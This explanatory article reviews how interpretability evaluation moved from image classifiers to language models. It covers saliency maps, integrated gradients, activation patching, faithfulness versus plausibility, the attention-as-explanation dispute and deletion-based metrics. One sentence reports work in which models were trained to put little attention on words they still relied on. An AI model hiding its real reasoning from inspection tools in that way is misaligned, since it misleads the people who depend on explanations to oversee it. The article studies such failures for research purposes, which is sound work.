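# Which interpretability evaluation lessons survived the move from vision models to language models

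## Image models, language models and the explanations being tested

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are mostly right, but it doesn't produce a description of how the network works. A wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one, so the field also needs tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computed.

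Many of these tests come from work on image classifiers between about 2015 and 2020. Researchers deleted the part of a picture that an explanation marked as important and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. They randomized the classifier's weights to see whether the explanation changed. They also planted a known cue in a model or dataset and checked whether the explanation highlighted it. From about 2021, many researchers turned to language models. How far the older tests apply to language models depends on how these models differ from image classifiers and on what researchers now want to explain.

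### From pixels to a saliency map

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each category it can recognise. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its first layer slides 96 small filters, each seven pixels square, across the image. Each filter responds strongly wherever a particular local pattern appears. The layer sets negative responses to zero, keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, and passes the result to the next layer, which does much the same with its own filters. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects. The last layers combine these responses into one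 score per category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For images, researchers usually draw these scores as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map.

The oldest of the common methods uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from an imaginary classifier that multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its weights would show which pixels matter. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The resulting map shows the size of the derivative at each pixel, taking the largest value among the three colour channels.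 Producing it takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%. Their network had learned from category labels alone, while the winning system, which was trained for the task, had an error rate of 29.9%.

A derivative describes only what a tiny change would do, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such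 as a black image. It adds up the gradients at every point on the straight line between the two:

$$\text{IntegratedGrads}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy case, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average slope of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points is usually close enough.

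Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. This work already showed in 2013 that what a part of the network responds to can differ from what the output depends on.

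### From tokens to the next token

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are units of text, often whole words and often fragments. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". A language model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. It then works with these lists, or vectors, one for each position in the text.

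Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020), and each layer has two parts. The first part consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, combines information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that processes each position separately.

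Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write in one line:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. They also show that an attention layer's output is exactly the sum of what its heads would contribute separately, which is one reason researchers think they can study heads one at a time. After the last layer, the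 unembedding converts the vector at each position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

### Changing activations

An activation is the set of numbers that part of the network produces while processing an input. Unlike the network's weights, it changes with the input. It might be the output of one head at one position, or the whole residual stream at that position after a given layer.

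To find out whether an activation matters, a researcher can overwrite it and see how the output changes. Ablation replaces the activation with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zeros or the activation's average over many texts. Activation patching replaces it with the activation that the model produced on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation copied into its place, and checks how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This second run is repeated for each activation of interest.

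Patching gives more control than ablation over which information is being tested. Activations in the Colosseum run encode that the text is English, that it states where something is, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If an ablation spoils the answer, the loss of any of these could be the reason. The Colosseum and Eiffel Tower prompts differ only in the landmark, so a patch between them tests for the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would test for the language instead. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, copying one layer-20 activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into the run on a sentence about the Colosseum changed the model's completion from "Rome" to "Paris". Patching remains a central experimental tool, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), though patching one site at a time can miss effects that depend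 on several sites together.

Experiments of this kind often aim to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that is supposed to carry out one task. The term comes from work on vision models, where *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for a group of features and the weights between them. In one example, a car detector responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs, a case of superposition. Language model researchers loosened the definition, and the parts are now often whole attention heads or MLPs. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a circuit in this sense need not be the smallest set of parts that performs the task.

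A well-known example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a very small transformer. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a text in which the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", appears once and then begins again with "D". One head has already recorded at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer uses this to find "urs" and raise the probability that it comes next.

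### No answer key

A classifier's answer for a photograph of a dog can be checked against the correct label, but nobody has the correct explanation of a trained network to check a proposed one against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that attribution must assign $d$ scores to an input with $d$ parts, with only one output to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit.

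The trouble persists even when the function is completely known. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline. A method based on Shapley values averages over the orders in which the two numbers could be changed from zero to their actual values, and gives each half the credit. Both sets of scores add up to the function's output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

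They looked for an experiment that could settle such questions and did not find one. If the pixels with the highest scores are changed and the output drops, the drop may come from the fact that the network has never seen such a strange image. Comparing the map with hand-drawn boxes around the object assumes that the network should rely on the object, but in one of their examples, a butterfly, the leaf under it contributed as well. A bad result could always come from the altered data, a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, and they saw no way of telling which. They therefore chose their method by axioms, general properties that any attribution ought to have. Axioms do not remove the problem either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but each fixes in advance what kind of attribution to consider and along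 which path.

Circuits also have no known correct explanations to check claims against. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their field had no consensus on how to evaluate results. They proposed treating claims about circuits as predictions, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will happen when its weights change. For neurons that detect curves, they set all the weights by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. This is strong but indirect evidence for their account.

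### What is different about language

Pixels vary continuously, so the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, which a classifier can process like any other picture. Words have no such midpoint, and integrated gradients can run on text only because the model first turns tokens into vectors. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline. They acknowledged that it corresponds to no valid text, whereas a black image is a valid image. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero, so a zero vector represents the least important input. This is plausible for the baseline, but it leaves open how the model behaves at the points between the baseline and the input, which are not words either.

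A classifier also produces its whole answer in one run, while a language model produces one token per run, adds it to the text and runs again. A 50-token reply therefore comes from 50 predictions, each made from a different input, and researchers computing an attribution have to choose which prediction to explain. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a translation system, they computed separate scores for each piece of the German output and found, for instance, that "morning" contributed most to "morgen". In patching experiments, researchers commonly avoid this problem by using prompts with a one-token answer. They then often measure the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers, such as "Rome" and "Paris".

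The largest change is in what researchers explain. Saliency maps concern the input, while patching and circuit analysis concern the model's internal parts. When researchers delete or replace an activation inside the model, nobody can tell by looking at the result whether it is normal or strange, as they could with a photograph that has a grey square on it.

### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that around 2020, machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing their own models since about 2016. They sometimes borrowed saliency methods from vision, but relied more on studying neurons, attention patterns and the information they could extract from a model's vectors. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018.

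The other community began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the series of articles that started with *Zoom In* in March 2020. Olah has said the term was meant to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which were facing growing scepticism. Several of the researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic, and the series turned to language models with the paper by Elhage and colleagues in December 2021. Many of the newcomers who followed came from outside NLP and were drawn by worries about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, where many NLP researchers never saw their work.

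So lessons from vision could reach language models by two routes, but few ideas passed between them. NLP researchers complained in public that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. For example, a popular guide by Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020. Patching every activation in a large model takes a great many runs, so researchers in the mechanistic community now often estimate the effects with gradients, the main tool of earlier saliency methods. They call this attribution patching.

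## Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Because plausibility doesn't depend on what the model computed, researchers can measure it without running the model.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a classifier for which the faithful explanation differs from the convincing one. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Suppose this classifier labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, which looks wrong to anyone who assumes that the classifier recognises animals.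 A heatmap that marks the dog is unfaithful but plausible, since a person would look at the dog.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that hides random patches of an image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. Afterwards, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. Explanations that highlighted the dog instead would presumably have increased their trust.

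### Judging maps by eye and by boxes

Early vision researchers mostly preferred saliency maps that highlighted a recognizable object, such as a dog. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced a way to make gradient maps less noisy, follows earlier work in judging maps by inspection. One criterion was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) points out that a series of saliency methods were published with only this kind of visual support, and that many of their maps later turned out to look much the same for a randomized classifier as for a trained one.

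Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, put a number on the comparison with a test called the pointing game. For each category of object in an image, the researcher computes a saliency map and finds its highest point. A point on the object, according to a box or outline that a person drew, is a hit. *There and Back Again* (2020) allows a margin of 15 pixels and averages over the $C$ categories:

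$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c}$$

It also gives results for a harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

This formula leaves out what the classifier computed. A program that found objects without consulting the classifier could get a perfect score, while the faithful map of the snow would count as a miss. Zhang and colleagues' map for the tag "father" mostly marked the child in the picture, and they concluded that the classifier may associate fathers with the presence of a child. That is useful to know, but the map would count as a miss if the box were drawn around the father. The pointing game suits their main purpose, which was to locate objects with a classifier that had learned only from labels. But as a test of explanations, it can't distinguish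 a bad map from a good map of a model that relies on unexpected parts of the image.

In language research, the counterpart to the boxes is human rationales, the words that people highlight as the reason for an answer. Agreement with these rationales has the same weakness as agreement with the boxes.

### The case for keeping the two apart

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should say whether they are measuring plausibility or faithfulness, and should test faithfulness separately. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

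"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Human rationales and correct labels don't help either, because they reflect what the model should do, and an explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes.

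Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with highlighted content words and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The experiment with the 27 students is likewise evidence that LIME's maps were useful. The reason to think the maps were faithful is that Ribeiro and colleagues had themselves put the snow into the training photographs.

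### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg then looked at how researchers test faithfulness without human judges, and found that the tests rely on three assumptions. They left it to others to examine how well these assumptions hold, and each has clear exceptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions would then be unfaithful. But different reasoning can produce the same predictions, as a snow detector and a real wolf detector would on the 20 training photographs. More photographs would separate those two, but no input would separate a program that adds a list of whole numbers from first to last from one that adds it from last to first. An attribution concerns only how the output depends on the input, so we can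 reasonably expect it to be the same for both programs. A circuit is supposed to describe the steps inside, so a faithful one ought to differ between them.

Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should therefore stay about the same when the input barely changes and the output stays the same. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is a counterexample. Its output is 1 at two nearly identical inputs, $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, but $x_1$ determines the output at the first and $x_2$ at the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero reflects this difference by moving all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

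This assumption is harder to use with text, because words can't change by a tiny amount. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used translations as the similar inputs. Their multilingual models classified sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Under the assumption, an attribution method should give similar scores to matching words, such as "8pm" and the German "20 Uhr". The average rank correlation between the scores for English and those for four other languages ranged from almost 0 to 0.72, depending on the method.

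Zaman and Belinkov also scored the methods against human rationales, and report that different methods came out best on the two tests. The difference at the top is negligible, since the best method on translations scored 0.651 against human rationales and the highest score on that test was 0.653. The gap was much larger for a method based on the size of the model's activations, which came second on translations with 0.70 but scored only 0.44 against the rationales. In the ICE study, the correlation between faithfulness and agreement with people was close to zero.

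Consistency across translations is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. A method that always marked the nouns would be consistent in every language while ignoring the model. A faithful method can also have low consistency if the model processes the translations differently. This may have happened with Thai, which the models handled less well than Spanish. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was 0.14 for Thai and 0.41 for Spanish.

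The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Researchers rely on it when they test a heatmap by erasing the words it marks. In "not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on "not", so a separate score for each word can't describe their combined effect. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse the assumption, and they conclude from it only that heatmaps can be faithful under certain circumstances.

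Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out and will diverge from the model on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample to a method can therefore expect to find one. The method might still be faithful enough for film reviews, though not for question answering. Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness. A graded score is more useful than a verdict that every method fails, but an average can hide the rare inputs on which an explanation is badly wrong. The judge in their example may be looking at one of those inputs.

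### The dispute about attention

Attention weights became the main test case for these ideas in text. Most of the classifiers in the dispute over attention were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier bases its answer on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Researchers often presented a heatmap of the weights as an explanation of the classifier's answer.

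Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance if they are faithful. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For a recurrent network, the correlation with gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. It was about 0.65 on both for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect the difference arises because a recurrent network's vector for one word also carries information about other words.

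They also expected that different weights would lead to different predictions. In one negative film review, the original weights made "waste" appear largely responsible for the verdict. Shuffling the weights while holding the vectors fixed changed the output by a median of 0.006. A search for weights as different as possible produced a heatmap that highlighted "was" instead, with practically the same output. Across the datasets, the search often found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. The diagnosis of diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. A few words probably identify the positive cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

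The correlations are the weaker half of this evidence. Chaszczewicz reports an objection from later work that agreement between measures is a good test only if one of them is already nearly right. Jain and Wallace had conceded that gradients are not ground truth, but they could reply that on all but one dataset, gradient scores and scores from leaving words out agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

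In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) challenged the way Jain and Wallace had chosen their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, but in a real model the trained network computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all, by making all the weights equal. On one news dataset the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, only went from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing attention there proves little. On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the classifier from eight random starting points. For notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights differed a good deal between these ordinary models, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.

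They then trained a complete second model to match the predictions of the original while moving its attention away. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The approach worked; on film reviews, a model with clearly different attention scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, since one network had to produce them for every text.

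In a final experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. They conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about words and labels. That conclusion is fair, but the experiment shows which words are useful for the task, not whether the original classifier relied on them in the same way.

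The strength of the evidence from the trained adversary depends on the model assumption, which holds that two models with the same predictions must reason alike. If that is true, their differing attention can't be a faithful explanation of both. Otherwise, each model's attention may be faithful to that model. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention, but see no problem for work that wants only plausible ones.

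*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes an experiment that gives better evidence against attention. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain words while demonstrably still relying on them. This shows that attention can mislead, but not how often it does in models that weren't trained to deceive. Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods for finding which input words mattered, because these typically follow the whole calculation from input to output, while attention weights describe one step in it. Whether attention misleads also seems to vary by task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained-adversary method failed to produce different attention in either question answering or inference between sentences.

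### Neurons that seem to have a meaning

Researchers often name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most, and automatic labelling of features uses similar examples. If the inputs share a theme, the name is plausible. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested whether such names hold across datasets in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from the last layer of BERT, a Google transformer that turns a sentence into vectors, and treated each number as a neuron. In text from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and mostly began with a date. In novels, they described people handling objects, such as a walkie-talkie or a business card.

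To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Some sets held the top sentences for a neuron, and others held the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 numbers). The rest held random sentences, but the annotators didn't know whether a set was random.

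| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them. But random directions were as good a source of patterns as neurons were, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a particular neuron is special. The patterns also changed with the data, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

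Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so each dataset's top sentences come from a different region. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction are likely to share a topic. Annotators also vary in how readily they see patterns. One found patterns in 56% of the sets, while another found an average of 1.6 per set.

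Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Most of these relationships didn't carry over to other datasets, but 1.9% of pairs held in all four, far more than chance would give. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. They studied one vector per sentence in one model and looked only informally at earlier layers, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Even an interpretation that held on every dataset would describe only what activates the neuron. The model's answer may depend on something else, as Zeiler and Fergus found with the lettering on the car.

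## Scoring an explanation by deleting what it marks as important

If a heatmap is faithful, erasing the part of the picture that it marks should change the classifier's answer. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, covering the snow should lower the probability of "wolf" more than covering the animal. A researcher can check this by running the model on the altered picture, which meets Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for tests without human judgement. It is difficult to combine the results of many such runs into one score that can be compared across explanations and models.

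### From a ranking to a number

In an early version of the test, Bach and colleagues took images whose pixels had only two possible values and switched pixels to the opposite value one at a time, so the test became known as pixel flipping. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended it to colour photographs.

The researcher ranks the parts of the input by attribution, removes the highest-ranked part, runs the model and records the output. The researcher then removes the next part as well, records the output again, and continues down the ranking. Plotted against the number of parts removed, the outputs form the perturbation curve. The curve falls early if the ranking puts the parts that matter first. Samek and colleagues summarise it by the average drop, which they call the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

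$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-ranked parts, $f$ is the classifier's score for the category, and $L$ is the number of steps. The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC is better.

Suppose a text classifier gives a probability of 0.90 that the review "A dull and lifeless film" is negative. Method A ranks the words "dull", "lifeless", "film", "and", "A". Method B ranks them in exactly the opposite order. Removing the words might then give these outputs:

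| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A's order | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Method B's order | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

For method A, the drops from 0.90 are 0, 0.35, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, which average 0.44. For method B, they are 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.65, which average 0.19. Both curves end at 0.25 because the review is empty by then, so the difference between the averages comes entirely from the order of deletion.

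Samek and colleagues used the test to compare gradient maps with two other kinds of heatmap. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, runs a reversed copy of the network from the output back to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. They took 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and replaced up to 100 nine-by-nine-pixel squares in each photograph, or 15.7% of the image, with random colours. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Bach, who had introduced LRP, also took part in this comparison, but the test uses only each method's ranking.

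They also removed squares in random order for comparison. On one collection of scenes, the gradient maps scored below random order. On photographs of objects, the heatmaps beat random order by much more than on scenes. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so removing any part of it lowers the classifier's score. The AOPC therefore depends on the images as well as on the heatmap, and a value such as 0.44 means little without the value for random order.

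### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measure the area under the curve instead. If $h_i$ is the probability of the category after $i$ of $n$ steps, and straight lines connect the recorded points, the deletion area is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

Lower is better. For the film review, it is 0.435 for method A and 0.741 for method B.

Petsiuk and colleagues paired the deletion test with an insertion test, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in order of importance, so a larger area under the curve is better. They chose a blurred start because a plain canvas can create false evidence. If the first region to appear on it is oval, for example, the classifier may label the image a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch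 from its surroundings. The two halves of the evaluation therefore already used different removal operators.

The comparison included RISE, their own heatmap method. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average probability over the runs in which that pixel was visible. Grad-CAM combines the responses of a late layer with gradients, and the sliding window is the occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus. The scores are for two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16:

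| Heatmap method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first in every column. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50, which they find natural because it is the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. All four deletion areas are lower, and therefore better, for VGG16, possibly because a less confident network starts from a lower probability, which leaves less area under its curve however good the heatmap is.

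### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought the test to text as part of a benchmark of seven datasets. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted category $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation marks as important. The two scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

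$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the marked words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without those words, and low sufficiency, because the words alone nearly restore the prediction. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident.

The table for the film review gives both measures. Removing "dull" lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.55, so the comprehensiveness of "dull" is 0.35. Method B removes "dull" last, and the output with only "dull" left is 0.60, so the sufficiency of "dull" is 0.30. For "dull" and "lifeless" together, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.10.

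Most attribution methods score every word but don't set a cut-off for which words count as important. DeYoung and colleagues tried a cut-off equal to the average number of words that people had marked in each dataset. Following Samek and colleagues, they also scored each explanation using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results, and they did the same for random rankings.

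LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets and the best sufficiency on six. On film reviews, it scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, where lower is better, while random rankings scored 0.058 and 0.330. Attention weights did much worse. On a fact-checking dataset, their comprehensiveness was 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random rankings, and the sufficiency scores were identical.

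LIME may do well on this test because it estimates importance by hiding words, which is also what the test does. RISE has a similar advantage on images. Several researchers have argued that deletion scores are themselves attribution methods, so a high score may only show that two methods resemble each other. Anyone who wanted the best possible comprehensiveness could skip attribution and search for the order of removal that makes the output fall fastest. I think this objection limits what the scores mean.

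A high score shows that a ranking predicts the effects of deletion well, but not necessarily that the same words mattered in the intact text, because the shortened text may be unlike the model's training data.

### When the output is generated text

A classifier gives one probability for one category, so a drop is easy to define. A language model's reply is a series of tokens, and researchers have chosen different quantities to track.

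Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, considered treating each generated token as a category. They found the probability of one particular token too sensitive, since removing words often took away nearly all of it. They therefore compare the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary before and after the removal, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

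The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. For longer replies, Zhao and Shan average it over every fifth token. The distance is never negative, so a removal that makes the original token more likely counts just like one that makes it less likely. ERASER's scores would be negative in the first case.

Another option is to keep the original reply fixed and measure how likely the model still finds it. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, do this for models that read images and text and write out their reasoning. If $X^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ steps of removal and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the reply, the quantity is

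$$f(X^{(k)}) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid X^{(k)}, y_{<t})\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A reply of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about 0.005, but its geometric mean is 0.9, so long and short replies are on the same scale. Each token's probability is also conditioned on the earlier tokens of the original reply, $y_{<t}$. If the reply names Paris twice, the model can predict the second "Paris" from the first even when the prompt no longer mentions France. The score may then understate how much the reply depended on the prompt.

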